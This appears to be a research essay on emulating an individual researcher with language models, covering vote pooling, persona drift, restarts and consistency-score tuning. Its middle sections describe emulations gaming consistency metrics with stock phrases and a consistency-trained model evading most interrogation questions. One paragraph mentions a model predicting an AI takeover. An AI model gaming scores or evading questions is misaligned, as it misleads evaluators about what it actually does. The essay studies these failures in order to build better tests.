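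Pooling makes an estimate with such an error look more precise than it is. Suppose the emulation estimates probabilities on a scale from 0 to 100, with A = 90 and B = 10. A single run is typically off by 10 points, and the mean of ten runs by 9.5. But on any one question the runs differ by only about 3 points, so the usual standard error of their mean is 1 point. Someone who used that standard error to measure fidelity would report a margin of about 2 points either way, although the estimate is typically almost 10 points from Alice's.

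If the runs are converging on the same character, they will agree more while becoming less faithful to the person. Letting them discuss the project could speed this up, since the Fermi teams became almost unanimous without becoming more accurate.

### How a vote removes an unusual view

In an example with ten yes-or-no decisions, Alice would do what most good researchers do on eight of them, and each run has a 90 percent chance of making her choice on each of those. On the other two, her view is unusual. One is whether to drop an explanation at the second patch, which each run has a 40 percent chance of doing. The runs differ only by chance.

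| Runs in the vote | Agreement on eight ordinary decisions | Agreement on two unusual decisions | Agreement on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | 97% | 35% | 85% |
| 11 | almost 100% | 25% | 85% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 2% | 80% |

With 11 runs, a typical result on the second patch would be seven votes for keeping the explanation and four for dropping it, so the four runs that acted like Alice would be outvoted. Adding runs makes this outcome more certain, because a vote gives the emulation's most likely answer, which here differs from Alice's.

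A single run is the most faithful on the two unusual decisions, which are largely why people consult Alice's emulation instead of a general model. A vote of three or 11 runs looks best only if judged by the last column alone. If each run had instead had a 60 percent chance of dropping the explanation, voting would have made the emulation more faithful, and 101 runs would have got it right 98 percent of the time.

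One remedy is to keep the tally as well as the winning answer. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) describes a similar problem in simulating group survey responses. Asking a model directly for the percentage who would choose each option worked better than having 30 to 100 personas choose one option each and counting the votes. A likely reason is that forced choices lose minority views. For Alice, a seven-to-four split is a good reason to ask her. The tally can't show which answer Alice would give, and it omits views missing from every run.

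Agreement between runs is weak evidence of fidelity. Ten runs of an emulation of Alice may agree because the emulation reproduces her view, because nearly every researcher would give the same answer, or because the model always answers that way. Ten runs of an emulation of Ben would help distinguish these explanations. If they give the same answer as Alice's runs on a question where he and Alice are known to differ, the agreement comes from the model or the question.

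### What several runs are good for

The best reason to repeat a run is to find out how much its result depends on chance. If someone copies the emulation's context at step 120 and continues it ten times, seven copies may add the third patch and three may drop the explanation. A single run would not show how close the decision was. Repeating the run takes none of Alice's time and shows where her answer would be most useful.

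Pooling also works better when the runs differ in more than their random draws. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) had 31 invented characters, including a pirate, a nurse and a psychoanalyst, judge which of two stories was more like a third. Each character ran on three models. A single judgment was right about 66 percent of the time, and a vote of about 30 judgments 75 percent of the time. Characters with an explicit method of analysis were slightly less accurate alone than characters who were ordinary people, but their errors were less alike, so they gained more from voting.

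Much of that improvement came from outvoting the weakest model. The best of the three models was right 71.9 percent of the time alone and 74.5 percent when its own 31 characters voted, so the other two models added only about another point.

A pirate persona can't be used in an emulation of Alice, because every voter is supposed to be her. The variety has to come from using different models or from giving each emulation a different part of her writings, as in the votes that trigger a consultation. An emulation with only part of her writings has less information about her, so it should pass a held-out test before it gets a vote.

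If all the runs share an error that is the same on every question, users can correct it by comparing the runs with some of Alice's own answers. For example, if the emulation's probabilities are always about 15 points higher than hers, users can subtract 15. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried a similar correction, using problems with known answers. It raised the typical gain from combining thirty runs from 1.5 percent to 4.3 percent, but did not remove the errors specific to each problem.

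Voting is also difficult in long research runs because every run must face the same question. Ten runs that start from the first step may have ten different explanations by step 200, leaving no common question to vote on. Copies made at step 200 face the same question, but they also share the same five patches. A compromise is to give the raw results from one run to several fresh emulations and ask each what it would do next.

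### Restarting with written notes

Restarting the emulation can be useful even if its answers are never combined, because each run starts with an empty context apart from the persona text. In the most extreme version, described in a reader's comment under Wentworth's post, the simulated researcher is woken again and again at the same moment, with written notes but no memory.

The commenter had in mind Wentworth's worry about asking for research from a future that an AI controls, rather than drift. If every working day starts on today's date, the model can extend the research without predicting the distant future. The commenter concedes that the model might still predict a takeover during the simulated day, but calls this a milder problem.

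The same arrangement would limit drift, because each run is short. How much it would help depends on the notes.

| Problem at step 200 | Restart without notes | Restart with notes |
|---|---|---|
| The persona text has lost influence | Solved for now | Solved for now, if the notes are short |
| The emulation has picked up the tone of its files and collaborators | Cleared | May return with the wording of the notes |
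| The explanation has five patches | Cleared, along with all the sound work | Returns, if the notes call it established |
| The description lacks the two-patch rule | Still missing | Still missing, unless someone has added it |
| The model leans towards the default assistant | Starts again | Starts again, perhaps from further along |

The emulation would normally write its notes at the end of a run, when it has probably drifted furthest. If it writes that the carry neurons explain the error "with minor exceptions", the next run begins with that judgment and none of the evidence against it. After several restarts, perhaps none of the recent runs has seen the original results. Short notes aren't necessarily safe either, since replacing older text with a summary didn't reduce drift in *ContextEcho*.

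It would be safer to record results as they come in, separately from conclusions. The notes should list each patch, the result that required it and the explanations that the emulation rejected. The next run can then reach its own verdict from the results before it sees the previous one. If the new run would drop an explanation that the old run would have kept, the disagreement is worth showing to Alice. If both runs read the same conclusion first, their agreement adds little independent evidence.

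## What happens when anchoring is tuned to a consistency score

Developers have to choose settings for every anchor, such as how often to repeat Alice's description, how many passages to retrieve, how strongly to steer, when to consult her and how many runs to combine. They usually try several values, score the emulation under each, and keep the value that scores highest. They can also train the model itself by rewarding it when its output scores well.

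Both methods improve whatever the score measures. If it measures agreement with Alice, tuning should make the emulation more faithful. A consistency score is much easier to get, because software can compute it without asking her anything, but an emulation can raise it without becoming more like her.

### Three scores for consistency

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to stop simulated people from dropping their roles. Simulated patients with depression, for example, tended to recover after a few turns of therapy. The team defined three scores from 0 to 1, with another language model as the judge:

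- *Prompt-to-line consistency* is the share of the simulated person's lines that fit the persona description.
- *Line-to-line consistency* is the share of lines, from the second onwards, that don't conflict with anything the simulated person said earlier.
- *Q&A consistency* uses five multiple-choice questions that the judge writes from the persona description. The simulated person answers them during the conversation, and the score is the share of answers that match the description.

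In symbols, P is the description, r₁ to r_T are the lines, and J is the judge's verdict, which is 1 for consistent and 0 for a conflict:

prompt-to-line = (1/T) Σ J(P, r_t)

line-to-line = (1/(T − 1)) Σ min J(r_i, r_t), with the minimum taken over all earlier lines i

Because of the minimum, a line fails if it conflicts with even one earlier line.

The judge for the prompt-to-line score receives each line without the surrounding conversation, so the score doesn't measure whether the line answers what the other speaker asked. For the Q&A score, the simulated person has the description in its context while it answers, so the score partly measures reading comprehension. The personas are invented, so none of the scores involves a real person's answers.

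Line-to-line consistency can rise as a persona fades. In longer conversations, two of the three models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested matched their persona descriptions less closely but contradicted themselves less. The team suggests that lines that depart from the persona usually agree with one another. The same could be true of Alice's emulation, whose sixth patch agrees with the first five.

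### Consistency as a reward

Abdulhai and colleagues then used a consistency score to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in three roles: a chat partner, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a therapy patient. The training worked as follows:

1. Small models held conversations of 10 to 60 lines in these roles, and the team fine-tuned Llama on them.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote new lines, with the whole conversation so far in its context.
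3. A larger Llama model judged whether each line fitted the persona description.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring lines more likely.

Only prompt-to-line consistency served as the reward. The table gives that score before and after training.

| Role | Untrained | Fine-tuned only | Fine-tuned, then rewarded | Fall in inconsistent lines |
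|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 | 95% |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 | 97% |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 | 72% |

The paper's headline claim is that it reduced inconsistency by over 55 percent. This seems to refer to the chat partner's score, which rose by 58.5 percent, from 0.619 to 0.981. The share of inconsistent lines fell by much more (last column). But the reward made almost no difference to the chat partner's score, because ordinary fine-tuning had already raised it to 0.980.

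The trained patient still drifted, but less than the untrained model. Its score fell from 0.953 in 10-line conversations to 0.877 in 60-line ones, while the untrained model's score fell from 0.738 to 0.571.

### Perfect scores for stock phrases

In an invented example, Alice is described as a dry person who numbers her objections and distrusts surprising results. Her emulation writes ten pages and, in doing so, faces five decisions that Alice has also made in private.

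Before tuning, the emulation accepts the carry explanation on page 3 and drops it on page 7 after an experiment contradicts it, as Alice would. The judge marks page 7 as conflicting with page 3. After tuning, the emulation writes "1. This result is suspicious. 2. Repeat it before building on it." on every page, and no longer says whether to keep the explanation.

| Score | Before tuning | After tuning |
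|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-line | 8 of 10 pages | 10 of 10 |
| Line-to-line | 7 of 9 pages | 9 of 9 |
| Q&A, five questions after each page | 44 of 50 answers | 50 of 50 |
| Decisions that match Alice's | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

All three consistency scores are now perfect, because the stock phrases fit the description, they can't conflict with one another, and nothing in the run distracts the emulation when it answers questions about the description. But the emulation no longer makes the decisions that people wanted from Alice.

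The metrics clearly allow repetitive dialogue to score well. In one example conversation from Abdulhai and colleagues' paper, Anaís is a social work student who also likes to cook. Her five lines are almost entirely about connecting people through food, she twice thanks her partner for his interest in her story, and she scores 1.0. In another, a student who is supposed to learn by proposing practical case studies mentions Napoleon's charisma in all five of his lines, mostly repeating what the teacher has said. He also scores 1.0. The conversations are there to illustrate the tasks, so they don't show that training made the model repetitive.

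The paper doesn't directly test for repetition or evasion. The closest evidence it has is from after training, when a language model rated the quality of ten conversations in each role. The patient got 35 percent for informativeness and 40 percent for adapting to the conversation. The team didn't report these ratings for the untrained model, so the low scores may have nothing to do with the reward. They do acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes of tone or view.

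### An interrogation that penalises evasion

Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICON*, later questioned the trained model and found something close to the feared result. In their test, which borrows from police interrogation, they ask ten questions about topics like age, work and family, then 40 more that each follow from earlier answers, and finally the first ten again.

The test's internal consistency score combines two rates. Cooperativeness, *a*, is the share of questions that get a substantive answer. The non-contradiction rate, *b*, is the share of answers that don't conflict with earlier ones. The score for each persona is the harmonic mean of the two:

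internal consistency = 2ab / (a + b)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two rates, so a simulated person can't get a high score by dodging questions. The table gives averages for 63 real people and for ten personas from each system.

| Who answered | Cooperativeness | Non-contradiction | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Nemotron personas, prompted | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
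| Twin-2K-500 personas, prompted | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| The model trained for consistency | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| OpenCharacter, fine-tuned on synthetic personas | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.16 |

The model trained for consistency contradicted itself slightly less often than real people did, but it gave a substantive answer to only one question in five. Many of its replies were unrelated to the question. When Kim and colleagues asked the basic questions again in a new session, its answers matched the earlier ones only 31 percent of the time.

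The consistency reward may not have caused the trained model's evasiveness. The test didn't include the same Llama model without the training, and the prompted personas ran on Gemini 3 Flash, which is much more capable. The Twin-2K-500 personas were also evasive, without any consistency training. The interrogation also differed from the training conversations.

Penalizing evasion is a clear improvement, but Alice sometimes doesn't know the answer yet, and an emulation of her that answers anyway is unfaithful. It should say it doesn't know as often as she does on the same questions. Rewarding substantive answers could also encourage invention. Personas on the commercial service Character.ai made more checkable claims than real people did, but the average share of claims that survived a web search was 0.79 for the personas and 0.95 for people.

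### When a simpler persona scores higher

A consistency score can also favour a description that leaves out most of the person. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for cases where nobody knows what the real person is like. The simulated person fills in a personality questionnaire, then chooses what to do in 30 everyday situations and answers 18 open questions. The score is the correlation between the traits the simulated person reports and the traits its behaviour shows.

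When a chat with an AI system was the only source of information about a person, written profiles generally gave higher consistency than the raw chat. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a profile may make scattered information easier to use, or that it may drop individual details and leave a simpler persona that is easier to follow. They warn that higher consistency therefore doesn't imply greater fidelity to the original conversation.

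The same choice arises between a one-page summary of Alice and her actual notes. A summary that calls her sceptical is easy to follow consistently. Her notes show her doubting some results, trusting others and occasionally changing her mind, so an emulation that uses them well may look less consistent. Someone who picks the material by its consistency score could therefore choose the summary only because it is easier to follow.

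The consistency score still has some use. The team also tested 75 public figures and fictional characters whose traits website users had voted on. Five ways of describing them ranked in the same order by consistency as by agreement with the votes. The link was weaker for individual cases, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.44. The simulated people's choices in the 30 situations also agreed more with their own questionnaires (average correlation across traits of 0.80) than with the votes (0.57).

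### The right number of "ums"

Tuning can also turn a simulated person into a caricature, because most scores rise when a trait is more visible. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid vague descriptions by specifying how often simulated customers should use features of speech such as hedges, polite phrases and filler words. They set each feature to one of four levels, from none to high.

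The score is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if customers with higher specified levels always use a feature more often, and 0 if there is no relationship. Compared with ordinary character descriptions, the specified levels raised the score from 0.15 to 0.57 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.24 to 0.63 for Claude Opus 5. They made almost no difference to the Gemini models' scores.

The features appeared about as often as specified, but not naturally. Politeness became a repeated "Thank you so much!", and hesitation became an "um" at the start of a sentence. The score measures how often a feature occurs, but not where. Similarly, an emulation could match Alice's average number of objections per page while objecting to a sound result and accepting a flawed one.

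Other simulations have exaggerated their subjects too. The friends who tested Wellyanto's emulation complained that it used too many emojis, and simulated students under strong steering expressed more self-doubt than real students did. A scorer that checked only whether the trait was present would have passed both.

An average score can hide exaggeration in opposite directions. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, give the example of two essays by a character who is neither extroverted nor introverted. One is moderate throughout, while the other swings between loving company and wanting to be alone. If each essay is given a single score, both get the same one. The team therefore scored every sentence and measured how much the scores varied within each text. An emulation of Alice that was too harsh on half its pages and too lenient on the rest would have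 the right average scepticism, and only page-by-page scores would show the problem.

### Who should judge

All these methods except the speech counts relied at least partly on language models as judges. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models have a more basic skill, identifying who is speaking. Each question presented a two-line exchange from a novel, screenplay or educational video, described four or five people, and asked which of them had spoken the second line. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 90.8 percent for human participants.

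The gap is probably smaller in ordinary use. Zhou and colleagues kept only exchanges where another model, Qwen-max, had at most 50 percent confidence in the right speaker, and they chose wrong options that resembled the right one. The models they tested are also old, and newer ones probably do better, especially since models that reasoned step by step did best in this test.

For tuning, the kind of mistake a judge makes matters more than its exact error rate. Zhou and colleagues found that models tended to judge by surface features such as speaking style. A judge that does this will prefer the setting that makes Alice's emulation sound most like her, regardless of whether it decides as she would.

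Judging whether a line fits a description is easier. According to the tables in Abdulhai and colleagues' paper, their judge agreed with human raters about 80 percent of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. But in one of their examples, which scored 0.4, the judge several times explained that a student's remarks fit his way of learning and then gave the verdict for a contradiction.

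When people only measure an emulation, such judging errors make the result less precise. Tuning makes the errors worse because it selects whatever settings score well. If a judge wrongly prefers long pages, a search over many settings will find the ones that produce long pages. *ContextEcho*'s judges disagreed about whether there was any drift, which is a reason to use several judges, but several judges may still all share a preference for style.

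### Dennett and four imitations

People who know the original well can serve as judges instead of models. In an early test, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett (*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, 2023). They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and then to the model, and kept the model's first four answers to each without selecting the best. For each question, participants tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five.

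*On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) reports that experts on Dennett's work chose his answer 51 percent of the time and readers of a philosophy blog 48 percent, while ordinary participants did no better than the 20 percent expected from random guessing. There were only 25 experts. If they either recognised Dennett's answer or guessed at random, they recognised it about 39 percent of the time, since 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.2 is about 0.51.

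This was an impressive result for GPT-3, but the experts were judging which answer Dennett wrote, not whether the model's answers took his view. The team had Dennett's new answers to the same questions, so they could have run a better test of fidelity by removing the style from all the answers and asking which of the model's reached the same conclusion as his.

Dennett also took part in the tuning. In *Limits and risks of GPT-3 applications*, Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel describe consulting him as they compared several ways of fine-tuning. It would be safer to tune the model to match his own answers than to win his approval of its answers, because people readily accept answers that aren't theirs.

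Later tests have used many more people. For its social media questions, *TwinVoice* mixes a real reply by the simulated person with three replies that other users wrote to similar posts, and the model has to pick the person's own. Because all four replies are on similar subjects, knowing the topic is not enough to identify the right one.

Across all the tasks, which also include private messages and fictional characters, GPT-5 picked the right reply 71.2 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 76.2 percent. On a smaller set that people also tried, GPT-5 scored 60 percent and the majority vote of the human participants scored 66 percent. But when GPT-5 had to write the reply, a judge gave it only 2.13 out of 5 for similarity to the real one in opinion, logic and style. A model can therefore be fairly good at recognising a person's answer but bad at producing it, which is what a research run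 mostly requires.

### Tuning on Alice's own decisions

A better procedure would tune the anchors on decisions Alice has actually made. The following steps are a proposal, because no published study appears to have combined them all.

1. *Collect private decisions.* Alice records what she would do at particular points in real projects, and why, before she sees any emulation's answer. The projects should be unpublished or newer than the model.
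2. *Divide them by project.* Some projects supply the emulation's material, others the tuning questions, and the rest a final test. Two decisions from one project may give each other away, so they belong in the same group.
3. *Ask late in the run.* For each setting, software copies the context at steps 50, 120 and 200 and puts the tuning questions to the copies.
4. *Choose by agreement with Alice.* Consistency scores can still reveal faults, such as an emulation that forgets its own results, but they don't decide which setting wins.
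5. *Check the controls.* The same settings run with Ben's material, as the wrong-person control, and with no persona, as the impersonal baseline.
6. *Run the final test once.* Nobody looks at it until the settings are fixed.

Choosing the setting with the largest gap between Alice's emulation and Ben's would be a mistake. A setting could widen that gap by making Ben's emulation worse, for instance if it works badly on his longer notes.

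The final test is necessary because luck usually inflates the highest of many scores. Suppose someone tries 20 settings that all truly agree with Alice 60 percent of the time, and tests each on a different set of 25 decisions. The highest score will average about 78 percent. Testing all the settings on the same decisions reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

Alice only has time to make so many decisions, which limits how finely anyone can tune the settings. With 50 decisions in the final test, a score of 70 percent has a margin of about 13 points either way. It therefore makes sense to compare a few very different settings, such as repeating her description every 10 steps or every 50, rather than every 10 or every 12. Training the model's weights on so few decisions would be riskier, because the model could memorise them. Even training on a large set of answers doesn't guarantee fidelity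 to each person, since Peng and colleagues' fine-tuning restored the spread of people's answers but did not represent individuals accurately.

### Scoring a change of mind

Some of the questions should test whether the emulation changes its mind when Alice would. She gives her view of an explanation, reads a new result and gives her view again, and the emulation does the same. The set must include results that wouldn't change her view, because otherwise an emulation that changed its mind every time would get full marks.

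Suppose there are ten such pairs, and Alice changes her mind in four of them.

| Emulation | Changes when Alice does | Holds when Alice does | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its mind | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 50% |
| Always changes its mind | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 50% |
| Usually responds as she does | 3 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 79% |

Line-to-line consistency would rank the first emulation highest because it never contradicts itself. Simple agreement would give it 60 percent because Alice usually holds her view. Averaging the two rates doesn't favor an emulation that always holds its view or one that always gives in. When an emulation changes its view, the new view also has to match Alice's, because it could drop an explanation when she would but replace it with one she would reject.

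This separates drift from legitimate development, but only for evidence that Alice has seen. It also helps to compare her reasons with the emulation's. If she changed her mind because of a flaw in the experiment and the emulation did so because the result was surprising, they will probably disagree about the next experiment.

### Problems Alice has never faced

The procedure needs Alice's answers, but people most want an emulation for problems she hasn't answered. Settings that work on her past projects may not work on new ones. In Li and colleagues' interviews, retrieval helped much less with unfamiliar questions than with familiar ones, so settings tuned on familiar questions might retrieve too many passages for a new problem.

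One partial check is to reserve the project least like the others for the final test. If Alice has mostly studied small networks, one could tune the settings on those projects and test them on her one project about large networks. A sharp fall in agreement would be a reason not to use the emulation on problems unlike her past work. A small fall would be encouraging, but a new problem may differ from all her projects in ways that they don't differ from one another.

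Alice could also work on a new problem while the emulation's answers stay sealed. When she faces the same decision, someone compares her choice with the emulation's. This is the fairest test available, but it takes as long as her research does and leaves out problems she never gets round to. Her project might also go in a different direction, so that the question the emulation answered no longer arises.
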